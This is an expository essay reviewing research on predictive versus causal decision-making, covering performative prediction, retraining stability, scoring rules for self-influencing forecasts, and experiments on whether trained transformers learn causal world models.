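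A lender can use the same credit score to decide whether to refuse a loan or charge more for it. Refusing the loan avoids any loss on it, so a good estimate of the default risk is nearly enough for that decision. A lender who charges more also needs to estimate how the higher charge would affect that risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it does little good to a patient who dies within the year. Using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, they fitted a model to 65,395 operations from 2010 and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, about 44% did. (The paper's text has 56%, but the 44% in its table fits the other numbers better.) They simulated giving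 the riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients, starting from those at median risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would live to benefit.

### Getting the order right

Tutoring is meant to change the outcome. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that even decisions about this kind of action do not always require accurate estimates of effects. Suppose an advertisement pays for itself if it raises a customer's chance of buying by at least one percentage point. If the true effect is three points, a model that estimates eight leads to the same decision as a perfect model. When the budget is fixed, it is enough to rank customers correctly by the size of the effect.

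In *Causal Classification*, Fernández-Loría and Provost describe settings in which predicting outcomes should work better than estimating effects. This is more likely when outcomes and effects are correlated, when a different threshold can correct part of the bias, or when there is little data on what would have happened under the other decision. They also report that models predicting outcomes did very well in a real online advertising application.

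If the adjusted figures are right, the school in the first example meets the condition about correlation. Struggling pupils are more likely to fail without a tutor (60% against 10%), and tutoring lowers their failure rate more (by 20 percentage points against 5). Giving 400 places to struggling pupils would avoid 80 failures, while assigning them by lottery would avoid about 44. The school could choose the better rule by predicting who will fail, without estimating the effect of tutoring.

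But it would have been lucky. McFowland (2022), in *Commentary on "Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation"*, accepts the theory but objects that organisations generally cannot tell in practice whether a model's bias pushes them towards the right decision or away from it. McFowland adds that a threshold can turn a tiny difference into a large one. In a deliberately contrived example, a firm advertises a high-interest loan only to members of a minority because the advertisement is very slightly more likely to pay off with them.

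### The case against relying on prediction

Wang and colleagues are much more sceptical. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS. They raise seven objections, including that developers measure the wrong outcome, that social outcomes are hard to predict and that people cannot easily contest a score. They report at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases, and argue that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

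Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. Wang and colleagues describe a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. Extra help at school will probably do little to reduce that risk.

Pupils like this can make a ranking by risk a poor guide to who should get a tutor. Suppose that 100 of the 400 struggling pupils fail 90% of the time with or without a tutor. The other 300 fail 50% of the time without one and 23% with one. The 400 pupils still have an average failure rate of 60% without a tutor and 40% with one, so the original table could be unchanged. If the school has only 100 places and gives them to the pupils at highest risk, it will prevent no failures. Giving them to 100 of the others would prevent about 27.

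Relying on prediction can also narrow the actions people consider. Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial, partly to prevent missed hearings. A more accurate score would not have led anyone to the idea of reminding defendants of their court dates, which made them less likely to miss hearings in a study that Wang and colleagues cite.

Their strongest claim is that they have never come across a problem where the best intervention can be found without causal modelling. They apply this claim to joint replacement too, arguing that patients with the same risk of death may benefit from surgery to very different degrees. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They found that visits to the doctor for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, so the riskiest patients did not seem to be in greater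 need. This evidence is indirect because it concerns symptoms before the operation, not improvement after it.

Wang and colleagues also object that the simulated policy would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. I find this the more serious problem, but a causal model would not solve it, because the question is how accurate a prediction must be before it justifies denying someone treatment. They concede their objection is weaker if the policy affects only the riskiest 1%, though more than half of those patients also survived the year.

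The two sides have since moved closer together. Wang and Kapoor co-wrote a 30-author paper with Raji and colleagues, which accepts that prediction alone is enough in many cases and not enough in just as many. They argue that it is enough when decision-makers already know how their decision changes the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes causal understanding that is already part of how someone has framed the problem from causal understanding that must come from the data. On this view, the person with the umbrella does rely on causal knowledge, but everyone has that knowledge. The remaining dispute is over how often a school, court or hospital already has the causal knowledge it needs.

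Kleinberg also worked with Solon Barocas on *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023). In its mathematical model, people have hidden states, which measurements give information about and actions can change. The measurement that best predicts an outcome in this model is almost never the best one for improving it. For example, a mock exam may be the best predictor of who will fail, but an eye test is more useful for deciding who needs glasses.

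### Risk against benefit in five trials

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) uses data from each of five randomised trials to compare treating the people at highest risk, treating those with the largest predicted benefit, and treating people at random. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery.

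People at higher risk seemed to benefit more in most of the trials, but not in job training, and the estimates were very uncertain. Targeting by risk tended to do better than random choice, though the difference was never statistically clear. The class-size trial was the only one in which targeting by predicted benefit was clearly better than targeting by risk. In most of the others, there was too little data or the recorded characteristics were too uninformative for a model to learn who would benefit.

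Sharma and Wilder then ranked people using estimates that included their actual outcomes, to imitate a much better model. Targeting by benefit now won in all five trials, and usually stayed ahead even after they selectively removed data to imitate confounding. This shows how much there might be to gain, but it probably overstates what a real model could achieve, because a person's actual outcome depends partly on luck, which no model could predict.

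There is also evidence that prediction can be worth using despite these problems. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net cost to the government in each case. They conclude that such tools deserve much more development and careful evaluation, but not that governments should necessarily expand these programmes.

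Kern and colleagues would require causal reasoning wherever a decision affects someone's safety, health or legal position, and they treat unverifiable assumptions as a warning against using the system. But they accept that purely speculative causal claims can do harm by creating false confidence. Judging by the five trials, organisations will often have to choose between a good estimate of risk and a poor estimate of benefit. They can at least test the two targeting rules by assigning them at random to different schools or clinics. They then need to estimate only the average result under each rule, which is much easier than estimating how much each kind of person would gain.

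## How a prediction can change its own outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. His reasoning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise it in *Performative Prediction*, was that a forecast with authority and a wide audience causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. For example, if a respected institute predicts that wheat prices will fall next autumn, farmers may sow less wheat, which may keep the price from falling. Morgenstern thought this problem affected predictions about society in general.

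The Lucas critique concerns people who respond to a policy, whereas these farmers respond to the forecast itself. Morgenstern was right that a public forecast can change its outcome, but the forecast can still be correct, because the outcome might change to match it.

Two papers argued in 1954 that a public prediction can change its own outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where voters may flock to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Suppose a pollster finds that 55% of voters favour a candidate, but knows that publishing this figure would raise support to 58%. The pollster needs a number that will be right after voters have read it, and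 it isn't obvious that such a number exists.

### Why some forecast comes true

Let p be the published forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and let y = R(p) be the outcome after publication. A forecast comes true if R(p) = p, meaning that p is a fixed point of R.

If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast is correct. Because the outcome always lies between 0 and 1, the gap R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. The gap is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. Simon's argument can also be drawn. The graph of R is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side that stays inside the square, so it must meet the diagonal on which outcome and forecast are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities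 at once.

The proof guarantees that a correct public forecast exists, but it doesn't show how to find it. To calculate the fixed point, the pollster would have to know R, which describes what would happen if the pollster published each possible number. R is a causal model of the audience, and polling data from before publication do not contain that model.

Continuity can also fail. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every pupil whose predicted risk of failing is above 50%, and the tutor cuts a certain pupil's risk from 60% to 30%. Any forecast above 50% makes the true risk 30%, and any forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 60%, so no forecast for this pupil can be correct. This is a serious limitation because thresholds are common in data-driven decision systems. In an election, R cannot be perfectly continuous either, because votes come in whole numbers, but the resulting error is tiny when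 the electorate is large.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Settling, swinging and selecting

Forecasters who do not know R often rely on the latest outcome. Three examples show what can happen when they always use it as the next forecast.

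Suppose a fifth of a club's members come to its monthly meeting regardless, and others are more likely to come if they expect a crowd. If the secretary forecasts attendance p, actual attendance is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 80% brings 60% of members. If the secretary then uses each meeting's attendance as the next forecast, attendance falls to 50%, 45% and 42.5%, and eventually settles at 40%, where 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. From then on the forecasts are exactly right, but the record doesn't show that they affect attendance. If the secretary had forecast that nobody would come, attendance would have been 20%, so the forecast is responsible for half the turnout.

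Suppose drivers avoid whichever route they expect to be busy, so that R(p) = 1 − p. If an app forecasts that 20% of them will use the bridge, 80% do. If it then forecasts 80%, only 20% do. When each forecast repeats the latest outcome, forecasts and outcomes swing between these two values indefinitely, although a forecast of 50% would be right every time. The app can approach 50% by moving each forecast only a quarter of the way towards the latest outcome. Starting from 20%, the next forecasts are 35%, 42.5% and so on, halving the distance to 50% each time.

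When each forecast copies the last outcome, the error near a fixed point is multiplied each time by roughly the slope of R. The slope is 0.5 for the club, so errors halve, and −1 for the bridge, so they change sign without shrinking. A higher forecast raises the outcome if the slope is positive and lowers it if the slope is negative. Whether the forecasts settle depends on the size of the slope, so even a self-defeating prediction can converge if people react weakly enough.

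The third example is a bank run, where R is S-shaped. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is then

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so three different forecasts would each be exactly right. If the newspaper starts at 50% and keeps revising its forecast to match the resulting true probability, its forecasts fall below 12% after ten rounds. If it starts at 65%, they climb towards 90%. The 60% forecast is correct but unstable, because the function's slope there is about 1.2, which makes any small error grow.

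The bank's finances are the same in the calm future and the panicked one. The first forecast determines which future occurs, and later forecasts will look accurate either way. Merton's rumour worked similarly, by pushing depositors' expectations past a tipping point.

### From single forecasts to models

A lender's model scores each applicant separately rather than publishing one number, and people may respond to the scores or to the rule behind them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) adapted the 1954 argument to this setting and started a new field of machine learning.

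Write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution, whichever model anyone uses. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes after somebody deploys the model θ. In Pearl's terms, D(θ) is the distribution under do(deploy θ). The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

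PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one person's characteristics and outcome, and the loss ℓ measures error, for example as the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

Such a model can be good in two ways. It is performatively stable if no other model would have lower error on the data that it produces. It is performatively optimal if its error on that data is at least as low as the error every other model would have on the data that model would produce. If predictions did not affect the data, the two conditions would be the same.

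An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows how they differ. Half the candidates for an exam took a preparatory course. If everyone is told they have a 50% chance of passing, the pass rate is 70% among those who took the course and 30% among the others. Higher forecasts encourage candidates and lower ones discourage them, so each 10 points above or below 50% raises or lowers the pass rate by 2 points.

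| Model | Forecasts (course / no course) | Actual pass rates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% / 16.7% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.1833 |

Retraining takes the model from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and soon to the stable 75%. The optimal model, which is optimal only in having the lowest possible error, isn't calibrated. It gives candidates who took the course an 83% chance of passing, although only 77% of them pass. The exaggeration lowers the error because it pushes people towards outcomes that are easier to predict, and discouraging the weaker group reduces the average error as much as encouraging the stronger one.

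Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term, learning, measures how well the new model fits today's data. The bracket, steering, measures how much easier or harder prediction becomes once the new model has changed the data. If the exam board switched from the stable model to the optimal one, the fit to current data would get worse by 0.0069, but steering would reduce the error by 0.0111. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, machine learning research had covered only the learning term before 2020. Steering matters most for organisations with power over people's choices. A video platform, for instance, can predict its users better by finding out what they like or by making their tastes more uniform.

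It is much easier to check that a model is stable than that it is optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one can test for stability by collecting data under the current model, training a new model on them and checking whether the two match. Confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce, which the current data do not show. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data the model's owner sees do not contradict the model. An organisation that retrains every month and sees no change may conclude that its model is correct.

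The framework also covers changes in people's characteristics. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict academic success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes two kinds of change in hospital data. A system that predicts which patients are urgent may change who comes to the hospital without changing what their symptoms mean. A follow-up visit that prevents a predicted readmission changes the relation between a patient's record and the outcome. Both can look like ordinary drift, such as that caused by an ageing population, and the usual response to all three is to retrain the model.

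### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable model. It involves three numbers.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce can differ by at most εd. The theorem uses the earth mover's distance to measure this difference, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes.

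The other two numbers describe the loss. The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and so how firmly the data hold the model in place. The smoothness, β, limits how much the loss's gradient, which tells training where to move the model, can change when the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

and each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In words, people's reaction to a change in the model must be weak enough that the next round of training makes a smaller change than the last one did.

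For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The club meets this condition with ε = 0.5, but the bridge narrowly misses it with ε = 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the guarantee depends on every one of its assumptions. In one counterexample, the loss is a straight line rather than a curve, so even a slight tendency in the data sends training to an extreme value. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 for ever, however weakly people react. Retraining can still converge when the condition is broken, as in the bank-run example, where ε is about 1.25 and the forecasts settle at 10% or 90%. But there is no longer a guarantee that only one stable point exists and that every starting forecast leads to it.

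When the theorem applies, stable models are also close to optimal ones. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. An organisation whose scores barely affect anyone can therefore retrain as usual and lose little.

These results assume that the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data, whatever happened in between. Merton's bank doesn't fit this assumption, because if it became insolvent on Thursday, a calmer forecast on Friday would not make it solvent again. Later researchers have extended the framework to cases where the data depend on the past as well as on the current model. The harder practical problem is that hardly anybody knows ε. A lender can learn something about it by comparing the data before and after a new model goes live, if nothing else important changed at the same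 time.

### Calibration without continuity

The school with its 50% threshold has no correct forecast for the pupil in the earlier example. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. Suppose the school has many such pupils. It forecasts exactly 50% for two thirds of them, chosen at random, and 50.1% for the rest. The first group gets no tutors and 60% of them fail, while the second group gets tutors and 30% fail. Overall, half the pupils fail, which matches the forecast.

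Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always do something like this efficiently, without knowing how people react to predictions. Predictions may influence outcomes in any way, including with sudden jumps, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits and the predictions do not change the characteristics the model uses as inputs. The resulting forecasts can be multicalibrated, meaning they match outcomes within many groups of people as well as overall.

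The method borrows from algorithms designed to stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Before each forecast, one of these algorithms adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from more similar cases and forecasts. It then looks for a forecast at which this total is zero. If there is none, it forecasts 0 or 1, whichever will offset its past errors. The search works because the weights change smoothly as the candidate forecast changes. The argument from 1954 therefore still applies, but the continuity it needs now comes from the forecaster's own weights, so the forecaster can guarantee it. After many rounds, the final predictor makes each forecast using a rule picked at random from the earlier rounds.

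The errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of forecasts deployed, the same rate as in ordinary statistics. For example, with ten calibration tests and 100,000 forecasts, by the theorem, the average error on every test stays below about four percentage points, with 95% confidence. But the organisation has to use these forecasts on real people while it learns.

"Calibrated" is meant here in a slightly weaker sense than the word suggests. Among pupils with a forecast of exactly 50%, 60% failed. The guarantee covers only tests that treat almost equal forecasts almost equally, as analysts do when they group forecasts into bands. The school has in effect assigned tutors by lottery, so a careful analyst could use the same records to measure how much the tutors helped.

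Perdomo then showed that such calibration may be of little use. In the example, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is 50% or lower, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who mixes evenly between 50% and just above 50% is calibrated, but everybody gets practically the same forecast while the outcomes are split about evenly. The forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. The error would be only 0.01 if the forecast were always 0%, which makes the event happen 1% of the time, or always 100%, which makes it happen 99% of the time.

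Those last two forecasts are equally accurate, but if they predict whether pupils will drop out of school, one leads the whole class to drop out and the other keeps nearly everyone in school. The example is extreme, since few forecasts have this much influence, but I think it shows that forecasts can be calibrated without being informative or leading to good outcomes.

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result for forecasts of collective action. In its model, members of a group face a shared risk, and each decides whether to trust a forecast of what the group will do, based on how accurate earlier forecasts were. Searching for stable, accurate predictions minimised the group's welfare with high probability. This could happen because helping to prevent a disaster seems pointless to people who believe a forecast that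 hardly anyone will help. Few of them then help, so the forecast proves accurate and people trust later forecasts more. Góis and colleagues could find better compromises between accuracy and welfare, but only by assuming they knew how the members form their beliefs.

### Paying a forecaster to be right

A forecaster who wants the best possible score may do something worse than one who only tries to match the outcome. Proper scoring rules are designed to reward honesty by giving forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but the proof that it rewards honesty assumes that the report does not affect the outcome.

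A little calculus shows what goes wrong without that assumption. If the report is p and the true probability is then R(p), the expected squared error is

R(p)(1 − R(p)) + (R(p) − p)²

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the probability exactly, and it is smallest when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The second part is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. At a fixed point, a small departure from the honest report adds almost nothing to this penalty, because the penalty is a square and starts from zero. But the same departure shifts R(p), and the error changes at a rate of R′(p)(1 − 2p), where R′ is the slope of R. Unless the slope is zero or p is 50%, the forecaster can improve the score by moving away from the honest report.

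In the bank-run example, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09. The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which raises its probability to 94.6% and lowers the expected error to 0.054. The scoring rule was supposed to reward honesty, but here it would give the newspaper a better score for starting a panic.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some relation between forecasts and outcomes that has a single fixed point but gives a better score to another report. Under mild conditions, the best-scoring report for a randomly drawn smooth relation is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear relations, the distance between the best-scoring report and the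 true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy examples, so the figure is little guide to how large the errors would be in practice.

For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that keeps the forecaster's best report as close to the truth as desired. But the rewards for accuracy under such a rule vary enormously. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a human expert who would earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near a half. No such rule exists for events with three or more outcomes.

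A better remedy is to change what the forecaster optimises. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the forecaster treat the outcome probabilities as fixed while choosing its report, then update them in light of that report and repeat. Retraining already does this, which is why it leads to stable points when it converges. A prediction market with many small traders comes close, because no trader can move the price enough to make distorting a bet worthwhile. The resulting forecast is honest, but if there are several fixed points, which one it reaches still depends on where the process starts. In the bank-run example, the newspaper would end up at 10% or 90% without aiming for either.

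### Learning from data that have reacted

Organisations usually try a model on some people before using it on everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the results of such a trial apply to the wider population when both the trial participants and that population react to the predictions.

Researchers have derived upper limits on the difference between a model's error in a sample and its error in the population. One part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the model was deployed, and a bigger sample does not reduce it if that share stays the same. The guarantee about what can be learned from the data therefore weakens as the model changes more of them.

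In the worst case, a prediction fulfils itself in the sample but causes the opposite outcome in the wider population. For example, a company might test a navigation app in San Francisco, where drivers behave exactly as it predicts, then release it to the whole Bay Area, where the other drivers do the opposite. The company could not foresee this from the trial data, and retraining on those data would make the model fit the San Francisco drivers even more closely.

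Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. If those changes were reactions to a model's predictions, then with 95% confidence the model's error, measured as log loss, would be at most 0.30 higher on the population than on the sample. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that margin and the reactions for 0.29. Giving everyone a 50% chance produces a log loss of 0.69, so 0.30 is a large margin when only 3% of people changed.

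The calculation shows how weak the guarantee becomes. It does not show how far a real model went wrong, because the records include no predictions that job centres acted on and the limit has to allow for the most misleading reaction possible. In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated job training for between 1% and 50% of another group, choosing those at highest predicted risk and assuming the training always worked. The limit on the error grew as more people received training, so the policy that helped the most people also left the agency with the weakest guarantee of its model's accuracy.

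They advise keeping the model trained before anyone reacted and using it on new people. The changed data make a poor training set, but they can be used to estimate how many of the new people will react. In the first German example, if the wider population reacts at the same rate as the sample, the share who react would be below about 3.1% with 95% confidence. But this estimate does not show in which direction people will react. An agency that knew how training affects a person's chance of finding work could predict the change instead of assuming the worst case. Without that causal knowledge, it has to allow for the rest of the country doing the opposite of what its trial suggested.

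## Tests of whether accurate predictors learn causal models

Training a system to predict might also give it causal knowledge. For example, if the easiest way to predict a planet's path is to use the law of gravity, a network trained only to predict paths could learn that law. Researchers can't check this for a credit-scoring model because nobody knows the true laws governing default, so they have tested the idea in simulated worlds whose laws they wrote.

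### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated solar systems. They wanted to know whether it would go beyond finding a pattern in the orbits, as Kepler did, and learn Newton's law of force.

Each of the 10 million training sequences listed the positions of one solar system's planets over time. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and represented each bin by a token, as language models represent pieces of words. The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens to predict the next one. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from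 assuming the planets don't move.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means training it a little further on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. If the network already worked with masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

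They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems, predicting only the size of the force. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions implied. They ran it on five random samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

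A small planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the positions alone do not reveal everything the force depends on. But the fine-tuning data also included two known forces from every test system, which is enough to work out the missing mass. Vafa and colleagues also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and it produced another wrong law.

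### The inductive bias probe

Newton's theory covers other quantities besides force, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner with only a few examples must fill the gaps with assumptions, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favour some assumptions over others. A network that has learned Newton's theory should fill the gaps with rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

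The probe starts with a proposed world model, meaning a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board. Different orders of the same moves can lead to the same board. The researchers invent a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state, fine-tune a copy of the network on it, and record the copy's outputs for new inputs. They repeat this 100 times with different invented answers. If the network uses the proposed states, its outputs should match for inputs that share a state and vary independently for inputs in different states.

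The orbit network did poorly on a version of this test for continuous states. Its extrapolations were often similar for solar systems in very different states and different for systems in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games, and all five predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one type of network to reproduce the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the resulting board still allowed the correct set of legal moves, which is all that predicting moves requires.

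The Othello result is weaker evidence against a learned model than the orbit result. The invented datasets gave each board a 0 or 1 at random, which penalises a network that gives similar boards similar answers, even though doing so is sensible for most real tasks. The trained transformer also learned to judge which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers altered the board encoded in a similar network's internal activity, and its predicted moves changed to suit the new board. These networks learn a lot about the board, but they do not reliably use that knowledge for new tasks.

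### Getting from ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the form of its data. The token for each bin starts out as an arbitrary list of numbers, so the network has to learn during training that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When they tried to recover the coordinates from the token representations that Vafa's network had learned, they got an R² of only about 0.86. The network had learned a rough map of space, but it was too imprecise for measuring distances, which the force depends on.

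One remedy is to use fewer bins. Another is to enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that neighbouring points have similar values. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. A likely reason is that a network forecasting many steps ahead uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into its sun or flies away. Bins limit this problem by rounding every prediction to an allowed value. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tried.

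The network now had an accurate map, but when it received up to 100 past positions, its method was still closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. The researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. When they gave it only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse.

The window matters because of how Newton's law works. Over a short time step Δt,

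next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. The network can fit an ellipse to 100 positions and extend it, but with only two positions it has no long curve to extend, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This explains much of what Vafa and colleagues found, but the remedy depends on already knowing the correct law. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew that applying Newton's law requires only the current and previous positions. The longer window gave more accurate forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one point. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would have picked the one that fits ellipses.

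Their test was also easier in one respect, because all their suns had the same mass, whereas those in Vafa's data varied tenfold. If the sun's mass is unknown, even a physicist needs a third position to see how sharply the path bends. Reading a force from a network's activity also does not show that the network would predict correctly if the sun's mass doubled. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would handle such unfamiliar cases.

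### What coping with change requires

The orbit networks had to do one task well in one kind of world. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two sets of theorems about agents (systems that make decisions) whose world or task changes.

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent receives some information, makes a decision and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Somebody intervenes on the world and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt proved that, except in a few finely tuned cases, if an agent has no regret after every intervention in a large set, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If the regret is small, the decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors shrink roughly in proportion to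 the regret. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions.

The invented barometer shows how decisions can reveal causes. Storms occur on 18% of days, however the needle is set. Suppose a gambler who can't see any instruments wins a prize for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm. We announce that somebody will hold the needle low with probability q, and that otherwise a machine will force a storm. The chance of a storm is then 0.18q + (1 − q), so a perfect gambler switches from "storm" to "no storm" when q passes 61%. If we announce that the needle will be held high instead, the gambler still switches at 61%, which shows that the needle doesn't affect storms. If we announce that the pressure will be held high, the gambler switches at 53%, from which we can calculate that storms occur 5% of the time when the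 pressure is held high. The proof combines many switching points like these.

The theorem requires the agent to do well after interventions on every relevant variable. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the conditions their payoff depends on, such as whether to take an umbrella. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect those conditions, such as whether to provide a tutor.

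Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do study agents whose actions change the world, but they vary the goals instead of the environment. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine every such P to within

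√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 50% and δ is 10%, this margin is about 24 percentage points for goals of up to 11 steps, 7 points for 101 steps and 2 points for 1,001. The method gives the agent a choice between two goals and uses the agent's action to estimate which one it is more likely to achieve. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked well on average even for agents that failed completely at some goals.

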